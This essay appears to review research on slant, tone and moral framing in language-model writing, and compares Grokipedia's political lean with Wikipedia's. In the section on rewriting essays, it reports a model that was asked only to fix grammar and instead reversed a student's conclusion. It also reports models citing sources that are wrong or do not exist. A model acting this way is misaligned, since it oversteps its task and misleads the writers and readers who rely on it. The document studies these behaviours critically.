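| Fear | 10.77% | 8.34% to 9.25% |
| Disgust | 9.35% | 7.19% to 8.32% |
| Anger | 8.04% | 6.11% to 7.72% |
| Sadness | 8.51% | 8.80% to 9.72% |
| Joy | 8.30% | 8.53% to 9.80% |
| Neutral | 52.16% | 53.65% to 56.55% |

The journalists' paragraphs showed more fear and disgust and less joy than those of any model, but the gaps were small. The journalists wrote about two more fearful paragraphs per 100 than the models did. Slightly more of the models' paragraphs were sad, so the models' writing wasn't simply more cheerful.

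All six were base models, so alignment tuning cannot be the cause. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that Meta's removal of toxic pages from the training data may have made its four LLaMa models less fearful and aggressive. The prompt could be another reason, since a headline about an earthquake may not give the death toll, which the reporter would put in the first paragraph. The researchers concede that people who had only the headline might also have repeated it or made something up, but paying people to write thousands of such paragraphs would have cost too much.

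These models are long obsolete, and the evidence on newer ones comes mainly from other kinds of writing. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) compared texts expressing particular emotions written by six models and by people. On a scale where low scores mean a negative tone, human texts about anger, fear and sadness scored close to zero, the bottom of the scale. GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored markedly differently, so their texts must have been less negative.

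The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that researchers consistently find model text more neutral than human text but disagree about whether it is more positive or more negative. However, one study it covers found AI-written hotel reviews more emotional than human ones. Hotel reviews are expected to sound enthusiastic or disappointed, and the models may have exaggerated that style.

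Tone is not political slant, which Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, measured with the same design. They took 2,100 news articles on seven topics, together with summaries by the outlets' own journalists and editors. Nine models each wrote three 250-word articles from every summary: one with no political instruction, one in a left-wing style and one in a right-wing style. For each text, a classifier estimated the probability that it was right-wing and the probability that it was left-wing. The political shift is then

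shift = (P_right − P_left) for the model's article − (P_right − P_left) for the human article

If the classifier gives a human article a 50% chance of being right-wing and a 30% chance of being left-wing, the article scores 0.2. If the model's version gets 30% and 40%, it scores −0.1, so the shift is −0.3, a move to the left. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out some of the classifier's own bias. If the classifier rated every text 0.1 too far to the right, the shift would still be −0.3.

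On average, the models' articles shifted left, and GPT-4's shifted furthest. When Trhlik and Stenetorp asked for a right-wing article, most models wrote one close to the centre. The base models' articles stayed closer to the human ones than the tuned models' did. Of the three models tested in both base and tuned versions, Llama 2 and Mistral leaned clearly left after tuning, while the tuned Gemma mostly wrote unbiased articles. This suggests that tuning can add a lean but doesn't have to. However, the base models got a text to continue instead of an instruction, so tuning wasn't the only difference.

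There is some reason to doubt the size of the shift. Trhlik and Stenetorp included sport as a control because match reports usually have little to do with politics, but they report that the models leaned left in every news category. If articles about sport moved left too, the classifier was probably reacting in part to the way models write. Subtracting the human article's score wouldn't remove that error, because it affects only the model's article. As a check, the researchers had five language models label the articles instead and got similar results, but those models might make the same error.

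*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another study from 2024, in which Fang and colleagues compared articles written by models with originals from the New York Times and Reuters. They looked for gender and racial bias, not for tone or political slant.

### Moral foundations and how to count them

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, holds that people judge right and wrong with several distinct intuitions. The usual list has five:

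- care, which concerns harm and suffering
- fairness, which concerns cheating and rights
- loyalty, which concerns betrayal of one's group
- authority, which concerns obedience and subversion
- purity (also called sanctity), which concerns degradation and disgust

The theory is relevant to slant because the foundations are related to politics. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reviews American research in which liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on the other three foundations, while conservatives weighted all five more equally. A text that discusses immigration only in terms of suffering therefore has a framing more typical of liberals, even if it recommends no policy.

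The simplest way to measure moral language is to count words. Psychologists have compiled dictionaries that list words for each moral foundation. A text's score for a foundation is the number of its words on that foundation's list, divided by its total number of words. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) used one of these dictionaries, the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.

Here are two invented sentences of ten words each. Suppose the dictionary lists "cruelly" and "vulnerable" under care, "unfair" under fairness and "betrayed" under loyalty.

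| Sentence | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council cruelly betrayed vulnerable tenants by raising their rents." | 2/10 = 20% | 0% | 1/10 = 10% | 0% | 0% |
| "The council raised rents, and tenants said this was unfair." | 0% | 1/10 = 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first sentence has three times as much moral language as the second and stresses care and loyalty, while the second stresses fairness. Scores for whole articles are much lower because most sentences in the news contain few or no moral words.

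Like counts of partisan phrases, these scores don't separate a writer's own judgement from a reported one, such as the tenants' complaint in the second sentence. "This was not unfair" would also count as fairness language. Many researchers now prefer classifiers, models trained on passages that people have labelled by foundation. A classifier can use context, but its scores are harder to explain.

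### Explanations of COVID-19 claims

Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, used a classifier of this kind on health information. They collected 1,498 false claims that circulated between February and July 2020, each with a professional fact-checker's article explaining what was wrong with it. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral then wrote articles about the same claims without the fact-checkers' evidence, so the paired articles match in subject but only loosely in content.

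The researchers' main conclusion is that the models' articles were less persuasive, less certain and less moral in their language than the human ones. They report less moral language for both moral foundations they examined, fairness and authority, but their results for the individual models support this only for fairness. All three models used significantly less fairness language than the fact-checkers. For authority, Llama 2 and Mistral showed no significant difference, and GPT-4's difference has a positive sign, which elsewhere in the results table means that the model scored higher.

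The fairness result may also be partly due to length. The fact-checkers' articles averaged 765 words and the models' only 335, although the prompt asked for about 800. Zhou and colleagues scored each paragraph separately and gave the article its highest paragraph score, which they hoped would reduce the effect of length. This may have increased the effect instead, because a longer article has more chances to include a strongly moral paragraph. If every paragraph had a 10% chance of being strongly moral, an article of four paragraphs would have a 34% chance of containing at least one, and an article of ten paragraphs a 65% chance.

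Zhou and colleagues showed 99 Americans pairs of articles of similar length, one by a model and one by a person, without mentioning AI. In about 62% of the 495 responses, participants preferred the model's article for clarity, and they preferred it almost as often for completeness and persuasiveness. They described the models' tone as calm and neutral and some of the human articles as "angry" or "accusatory". They were more likely to find a model's article persuasive when it used less authority language than the human article it was paired with.

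Less moral language isn't necessarily a defect. A fact-checker's anger about a fake cure may be justified, but readers who already distrust fact-checkers could take it as a sign of bias. The study did not assess accuracy, so the preference is not evidence that the models were more accurate. Participants gave the models credit for citing reputable sources, but Zhou and colleagues point out that models do this even when the citations are wrong or don't exist.

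### What summaries leave out

A summary omits most of the original's words, which may include the moral ones. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) give the example of an article that quotes environmental groups harshly condemning an American climate plan. A summary could accurately state that the groups "criticized the US plan", but readers would not learn how harsh the condemnation was or that the journalist chose to quote it.

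Liscio and colleagues took 60 news articles in which people had already marked the morally loaded words, and had three models summarise each one in up to 200 words, using five different prompts. Crowd workers and media experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how well Llama 3's summaries preserved the moral framing of the original articles.

| Prompt | Marked moral words kept, on average | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
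|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Summarise it and preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| List the moral words first, then keep them | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Keep the words on a list from a trained classifier | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Keep the words on a list from human annotators | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

Asking for the moral framing helped, and supplying a list of words helped more. Automatic measures of summary quality stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop with the second prompt. Crowd raters scored both kinds of summary made with a supplied word list significantly higher than the other three. The eight experts, who covered only 24 articles, rated the plain summaries significantly lower than those from the other four prompts, but their ratings didn't differ clearly among those four.

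Summaries made with the human annotators' list kept the most moral words but did not get the best ratings. Across summaries, the number of moral words kept did not correlate significantly with the crowd's ratings. Liscio and colleagues suspect that a model with many words to preserve has less room for the article's main points. The dictionary method also calls for caution, because two summaries with the same count can differ a lot in how faithful they seem to a reader.

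Dropped quotations account for part of the loss of moral words. Quotations made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the marked moral words. The articles had an average of 4.27 quotations, and the plain summaries kept 1.15 of them. When the model listed the moral words first, its summaries had an average of 3.98 quotations.

The experts also noticed moral language that the models had added. Liscio and colleagues sorted the experts' comments into categories, and added moral framing accounted for 23% of the labels for summaries when the model had made its own list, compared with 2% when it used the classifier's list. A model that looks for moral words in a neutral passage may apparently add some. The researchers see a risk that models project their own moral biases onto the news.

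This study included no human summaries, so it can't show that models lose more moral language than an editor would in a 200-word summary. It also didn't test for political slant, but a loss of moral language could produce some. Suppose an article quotes a campaigner who calls a law "a betrayal of our children" and an official who calls it "a proportionate measure". A summary that puts both quotes into neutral words removes much more from the campaigner's statement than from the official's.

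### Rewriting people's own texts

People also use chatbots to improve their own writing. The model then has the full text, so a change of meaning is harder to excuse than when it writes an article from a headline.

Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini rewrite speeches from the US Congress, student essays and Facebook posts. One prompt was to improve the grammar and make other necessary revisions, and the other was to rephrase the text. They then used classifiers trained on the original texts to predict facts about each author, such as party and age. The rewrites made the predictions only slightly less accurate. When a correct prediction of a speaker's party became wrong, though, it changed from Republican to Democrat much more often than the reverse. Classifiers also tended to overestimate how strongly people whose posts were rewritten would endorse the moral foundations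 in a questionnaire.

The result doesn't establish that the models moved Republican speeches to the left. Most rewrites were very close to the originals in meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. The classifiers may have picked up on formality or vocabulary that happened to be more common among Democrats. The classifiers also drew on congressional records going back to the 1870s, and what distinguished a Democrat's speech then has little to do with the left today.

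Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used newer models and a better comparison. They started with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own, which drew on the same comments.

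The students' use of words for any one emotion typically changed by less than 5%. In the models' general revisions, positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. This doesn't fit the idea that models make everything calmer. The rise could be partly arithmetic, because the models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives. If a model replaces "I think it's a good idea" with a dense sentence about "significant benefits", the share of emotional words can rise even though the writer sounds more detached.

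Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed the first part to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite. It also removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models often altered conclusions like this and shifted the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Their evidence for the direction of the shift is mostly examples. They also show that all three models moved the essays the same way on an automatic map of meaning, but a shared formal style might explain some of this.

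In a separate experiment, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o classified the essays. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among people who relied heavily on GPT-4o-mini than among those without access. For example, if 30% of the essays written without access had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

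The experiment assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written something neutral without it. Participants who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays similar to those of the group without access. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

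These results concern stance and tone more than political slant, because neither self-driving cars nor the value of money divides left from right very clearly. The closest recent evidence on political text comes from *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), in which models rewrote liberal news headlines to make them more acceptable to conservatives. The first attempt changed mainly surface wording and made no difference to human readers. A more substantial reframing increased conservatives' trust in the headlines and their willingness to engage with them, without putting liberals off.

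In the same study's first experiment, six OpenAI models simulated the readers. All six predicted a robust effect that did not appear in people. A researcher who used a model to judge whether an edit had changed a text's slant could likewise find a difference that readers wouldn't notice.

### Moral questionnaires

Researchers can also ask models for moral judgements instead of analysing their writing. Kirgis gave 21 models a survey of 116 short scenarios, each describing a violation of one moral foundation. In a fairness scenario, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam. In a loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. The models rated how wrong each action was, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and Kirgis subtracted the average rating that Americans had given in an earlier survey.

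On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis considers this a liberal pattern and found that larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The pattern differs somewhat from a liberal person's, since models that were strict about care also tended to be strict about authority and sanctity. This may be because developers train them to avoid anything toxic.

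Kirgis had only one human sample for comparison, published in 2015, and says the study cannot identify which stage of training is responsible. Models from the same company resembled one another, as one would expect if tuning mattered, but they may also share pretraining data.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied how seven base models and their tuned versions represent moral foundations internally. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. For each foundation, such as care, the researchers averaged these numbers over scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that represents that foundation. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation.

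Every base model distinguished all five moral foundations, though by a low threshold. For all 35 combinations of model and foundation, at the layer that worked best, a post about the foundation lay further along that foundation's direction than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. The effect of tuning on these distinctions varied between developers. It made care more distinct in the smaller Llama 3.1 model and made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model.

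The directions also affect behaviour. When Yu and colleagues added the care direction to a model's internal numbers, its answers to a moral questionnaire gave more weight to care, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This worked in 68 of 70 combinations. Strengthening loyalty, authority or sanctity also tended to make a model's stated political ideology more conservative, as the theory predicts. So pretraining seems to be enough to teach a model to tell the foundations apart, and tuning alters how it uses them. But a model can recognise an appeal to loyalty without favouring loyalty, so the base models' results don't show that pretraining produces the liberal pattern in Kirgis's survey.

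### From questionnaires to articles

For several reasons, a model's answers to a moral questionnaire are probably only weakly connected to the moral language of its articles. A stronger connection would be useful because questionnaires are much cheaper to run.

Answering a questionnaire means giving a verdict, which news writers usually avoid. A model might rate the disloyal employee's joke as harmless and still write "betrayed" in a story about a party split, because the party's leader used the word. The subject also affects the wording, since any report of a trial will mention laws and judges, whatever its writer thinks of authority. Both sides of a dispute can also appeal to the same foundation. Opponents of abortion talk about protecting the unborn and supporters about protecting women, so a high score for care would not show which side an article favoured.

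Kirgis cites earlier work in which models gave inconsistent results on the scenario survey and on an older questionnaire that asks how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong. If results differ between judging examples and endorsing principles, they could easily differ again when a model writes an article.

Kirgis compared the models' ratings with the moral vocabulary in the comments they gave to justify each rating. The ratings and vocabulary agreed to some extent. Models from xAI, for instance, used less language of care and fairness than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But a comment explaining a verdict on cheating will naturally be about fairness, and writing one is a very different task from choosing words for a news story.

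The COVID-19 explanations come closer to testing whether questionnaire answers predict a model's wording, and there the prediction would have been wrong. In Kirgis's survey, OpenAI's models were stricter than people about fairness and more lenient about authority. In the explanations, GPT-4 used less fairness language than the fact-checkers and, going by the results for individual models, more authority language. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and professional fact-checkers are not the American public. With Yu and colleagues' method, a researcher could test this more directly by strengthening the care direction in a model, having it write the same news story again, and checking whether the wording changed along with the questionnaire answers.

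## Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI launched the site on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Nearly all of its first articles shared a title with a Wikipedia article, so researchers had hundreds of thousands of matched pairs to compare.

Musk had long accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias. He called it an "extension of legacy media propaganda" (Triedman and Mantzarlis, *What did Elon change?*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that shortly before the launch of Grokipedia, his replacement for Wikipedia, he said Grok would look at a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly. Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales has called Musk's claims about the site "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is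 online after it briefly crashed out*.

Other AI systems now cite Grokipedia, so its slant can reach people who never visit it. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) mentions an analysis that found about 356,000 such citations by March 2026, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million.

### How much of the text comes from Wikipedia

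Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded almost all of Grokipedia's launch version, 883,858 articles, and compared it with Wikipedia as of 28 October. Of these articles, 56% ended with a notice that the content came from Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse with attribution. xAI had mostly chosen popular subjects. The launch version had only about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles received roughly 69% of that site's page views.

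To measure how closely the texts matched, the researchers cut each article into passages of 250 tokens and used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and those without it averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the words are the same. A high score also does not rule out slant, because changing one word can alter a judgement without changing the score much, as Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge.

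The missing notice doesn't prove that Grok wrote an article from scratch. One entry without the notice, on an Indian power station, reproduces Wikipedia's text, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok rewrote controversial articles most often. Of the 2,056 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93.1% lacked the notice, compared with about 44% of all articles. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, that pages were most likely to be rewritten if they had many references or if Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing one another's work. Very popular pages were more likely to stay as they were, other things being equal.

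In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) took the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia. The pairs fell into two groups, with 34% very similar and 66% clearly different. An average over the whole encyclopedia is therefore a poor measure of its political articles, since it includes many near-copies about subjects such as power stations and minor aristocrats.

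### Changes since the launch

Grokipedia has changed several times, and most studies describe an early version. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the same 1,394 articles and found that the average length fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500. Shorter articles have less room for dubious sources and loaded phrases, so some early results may no longer hold to the same extent.

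DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026. They also found that editing stopped on 24 April, with thousands of readers' suggestions stuck "in review". Grok was processing suggestions again by the end of September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). On 1 October, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported version 0.3, which had a new design.

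*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) examined articles on controversial topics, and *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) examined biographies of politicians.

| Date | Change to Grokipedia | Who collected articles around then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Launch of version 0.1 | Triedman and Mantzarlis; Hadad and colleagues |
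| November to December 2025 | Version 0.2 | Mohammadi and Yasseri; Eibl and colleagues |
| February 2026 | None reported | Koch and Posztos, first round |
| March 2026 | Apparent mass rewrite | Vlahos and colleagues, 12 days later |
| April 2026 | Editing stops | Nobody |
| September to November 2026 | Editing resumes; version 0.3 | Koch and Posztos, second round |

Koch and Posztos are the only ones who measured political slant both before and after the March rewrite.

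### Biographies of American politicians

Koch and Posztos compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of Democrats and Republicans, from Andrew Jackson to current members of Congress. Their sample had 1,162 pairs of biographies in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections.

They used a classifier called Political DEBATE, which reads one sentence at a time. It estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supports liberals. Koch and Posztos average each probability over all the sentences in a biography and subtract:

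lean = average P(author supports conservatives) − average P(author supports liberals)

lean shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

A positive shift means that Grokipedia's version sounds more like the work of a conservative than Wikipedia's does.

Their example is Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who in 2019 signed a law banning abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detected. Wikipedia's sentence gives the date, the bill's nickname and what it prohibits. Grokipedia's sentence has the same facts, adds that a heartbeat is typically detectable at around six weeks, and opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. If it gave support for liberals a probability of zero in both, the lean was about 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and about 1 for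 Grokipedia's.

Most sentences in a biography are about schools, elections and offices, so the scores for whole articles are much lower. DeWine's biography has a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a shift of 0.126. The same shift would result if about one sentence in eight changed as much as the one about abortion. The average shift for Republicans in February was also 0.126.

| February 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
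|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 572 | 590 |
| Share that moved right | 89% | 53% |
| Average lean shift | +0.126 | +0.001 |
| Change in P(author supports conservatives) | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Change in P(author supports liberals) | +0.002 | +0.043 |

In the Democrats' biographies, the liberal and conservative probabilities rose by about the same amount, so the text became more opinionated in both directions but its average slant barely changed. In the Republicans' biographies, only the conservative probability rose noticeably. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, including those of athletes and musicians, the average shift was just 0.002.

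A count of partisan phrases, which is similar to Rozado's test of chatbots and does not use a language model, showed the same pattern. Phrases typical of Republicans in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but they were not more common in its biographies of Democrats. In November, the average shift was 0.125 for Republicans and 0.000 for Democrats. For the same politicians, the March rewrite also made almost no difference.

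### Why the average Democrat barely moves

Koch and Posztos then asked whether a politician's ideology predicts the shift better than party does. For 1,022 politicians they had a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. It runs from about −1 for the most liberal to about +1 for the most conservative, and doesn't depend on what any encyclopedia says. The line that best fits the November data is

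shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

| Ideology score | Calculation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.067 − 0.091 | −0.024 (slightly left) |
| −0.3 | 0.067 − 0.068 | −0.001 (almost none) |
| +0.5 | 0.067 + 0.114 | +0.181 (clearly right) |

The shift is zero at an ideology score of about −0.295. Democrats below that score move left and those above it move right, so a group centred near it has an average shift close to zero. The gap between politicians on the left and right still widens, because the lean rises by 0.437 for each unit of ideology on Grokipedia, compared with 0.210 on Wikipedia. Politicians at −0.4 and +0.5 are 0.393 apart on Grokipedia and 0.189 apart on Wikipedia.

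The ratio between the two slopes is 2.08, and it changes little across subsamples. It is 2.02 for current members of Congress, and between 1.94 and 2.33 within each party and among the pairs most similar in length.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. The stretching seems well established, but it is uneven. A Democrat at −0.3 does not move, while a Republican at +0.3 moves right by 0.135. The constant in the formula adds a rightward shift of 0.067 for everyone. Such a shift could mean that Grok favoured conservatives, but also that Wikipedia leaned left by that amount and Grok corrected it.

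A more serious problem is that the classifier cannot distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. "She voted against every gun-control bill" describes a senator's record, and "She stood up for law-abiding gun owners" praises it, but the classifier might attribute both to a conservative author. Koch and Posztos point out that Wikipedia's own slope suggests this happens. An encyclopedia could therefore have a slope twice as steep because twice the share of its sentences covered policy positions, even if it favored no side.

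The DeWine sentence looks more like a difference in framing, since it mentions his convictions before the event and uses the anti-abortion movement's name for itself. But it is also a fair description of DeWine. People would have to label a sample of the sentences by hand to find out how much of the shift is description rather than framing.

### Four models as judges

Vlahos and colleagues used language models to compare whole Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about 1,394 politicians who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does, which calls for presenting significant viewpoints fairly and avoiding judgemental language.

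Grokipedia received non-neutral ratings 39% of the time, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia. Bias in favour of the politician was more common than bias against them, especially on Grokipedia.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

Across both encyclopedias, Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. All four judges gave the same rating only 24% of the time. The share of Grokipedia articles rated neutral would have been about five in six with DeepSeek as the only judge, and less than one in six with Claude.

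The 39% therefore depends on the choice of judges as much as on Grokipedia's text. Without Claude, about 24% of the ratings for Grokipedia and 18% of those for Wikipedia would be "biased". No judge has a correct threshold for when praise becomes bias, so the ratings can't establish what proportion of either encyclopedia is biased.

The ratings are better evidence for the comparison between the two encyclopedias, because a judge's strictness applies to both and largely cancels out. All four judges rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Even Grok, which might have been lenient towards its own writing, did so, though by a small margin. It rated 976 Wikipedia articles and 914 Grokipedia articles neutral.

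Vlahos and colleagues infer from Grok's verdict that the slant is in the text and not in the judges. This inference is somewhat too strong, because Grok's verdict is evidence against self-preference, but all four judges could share another preference. All four were probably trained on a lot of Wikipedia, and may have learned to treat its style as neutral. When the researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt for 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. That shows the definition wasn't responsible for the ratings, but removing it wouldn't eliminate a preference acquired in training. The researchers have not yet compared the ratings with those of human readers.

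The study also tested whether politicians' ratings varied with their party's ideology, using existing expert scores of parties on nine dimensions. Differences here are for each standard deviation on a dimension. On Grokipedia, ratings were 0.221 points higher for politicians from parties further to the economic right and 0.095 points lower for those from parties more supportive of LGBT equality. On Wikipedia, economic ideology made no significant difference, and ratings were 0.077 points higher for politicians from parties more supportive of LGBT equality. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and about 6% in Wikipedia's.

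These effects are modest on a five-point scale. The judges also found some slant in Wikipedia, in favour of social liberals, so the comparison is not simply between a partisan encyclopedia and a neutral one.

### The sources cited

Mohammadi and Yasseri measured slant through the news outlets that each article cites. They scored each outlet from left to right based on its social media audience, then compared the average scores for the Grokipedia and Wikipedia versions of each article. Versions with very similar texts also had similar sources. When the texts differed, Grokipedia's sources were further right on average, though in many individual articles they were further left. Even in this group, the news outlets Grokipedia cited most were mainly left-leaning.

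The largest rightward shifts were in articles on religion, history, and literature and art, not politics. The method covers only widely shared news outlets, so it leaves out books, government documents and most academic journals. It also counts every citation of an outlet the same way, whether the article relies on the outlet or criticises it.

Triedman and Mantzarlis looked at the reliability of sources instead. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources they have often argued about, with a verdict on each.

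| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The list covers only a minority of citations. Grokipedia also cites about twice as many sources, which explains part of the ninefold difference in the last row. Musk complains that Wikipedia's editors misjudge sources, so he is unlikely to accept their list as a standard. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with ratings that combine several outside assessments of news sites, and again found that Grokipedia used a larger share of low-quality sources.

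Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Such citations are a tiny fraction of the total. Unreliable sources are also not always right-wing; Grokipedia cited the Chinese state newspaper Global Times 2,903 times.

In about 1,050 cases, the source was a conversation with Grok itself. The entry on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt says that a food contamination scandal affected public trust while he was prime minister. The entry cites a chat in which Grok made this claim after a user asked it to "dig up some dirt" on him.

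PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, also found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new material often lacked a supporting citation or was misleading or opinionated.

### Contested topics and opening sections

Eibl and colleagues compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles on abortion, cannabis legalisation, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. They scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right), using a classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles.

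Both encyclopedias were left of centre on most topics, but Grokipedia was to the right of Wikipedia on all six. Its average on gun control and cannabis was about 0.6, which is right of centre. On four of the topics, its sentences were also more split than Wikipedia's between a clearly left group and a clearly right group. An average would make such an article look moderate, even if it contained strong statements from both sides.

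Eibl and colleagues also compared where left-leaning and right-leaning sentences appeared. They looked at the first 18% of each article, because earlier research suggests that people read about that much of a web page. The two encyclopedias gave left-leaning sentences similar prominence there, but Grokipedia tended to put right-leaning ones higher up than Wikipedia did.

These results come from only 12 articles, in six pairs, so they are weak evidence about the two encyclopedias as a whole. The way the classifier identifies left-leaning text is also questionable. It labelled as left-leaning a sentence that reports how many children and adults died in the Sandy Hook school shooting and says that the deaths renewed calls for federal action. The sentence is factual, though left-leaning newspapers may mention this fact more often. Both encyclopedias may therefore have been rated left-leaning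 partly because they cover the same facts as those newspapers. The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more reliable, for the same reason as with the LLM judges.

Hadad and colleagues studied only the opening section of each article, which is often all that people read. They used Gemma 3, a small model from Google, to classify whether each sentence praised its subject and whether it focused on conflict or controversy. An article's praise score is the share of sentences in that section that contain praise.

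The two encyclopedias' scores were moderately correlated. The correlation was 0.47 for praise and 0.41 for conflict across 170 pages on US politics, and 0.65 for both in geopolitics. The exceptions were mostly in US politics, where Grokipedia's openings had more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's for several figures, including Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth. The same was true of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones.

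The paper's introduction says instead that Grokipedia has "more conflict-oriented and moralized framing". But the results show less conflict for those politicians, and the study did not measure moral language. Moral language is different from praise. "He is a gifted speaker" is praise without a moral claim, while "he betrayed his voters" appeals to loyalty and praises nobody. To support the word "moralized", the researchers would have needed a moral dictionary or a classifier for moral foundations.

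The study also looked at who supports or opposes whom in each article, and found that Grokipedia mostly kept Wikipedia's account. This evidence suggests that Grokipedia's slant lies more in how it describes certain people than in its account of what they did.

### Slant already in Wikipedia

If Wikipedia leans left, an encyclopedia that corrected the slant would appear to lean right by comparison. There is some evidence that Wikipedia does lean left. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite early work by Greenstein and Zhu, who found a modest left-leaning slant that weakened over time. Vlahos and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Rozado, which found that Wikipedia's articles tend to associate right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones.

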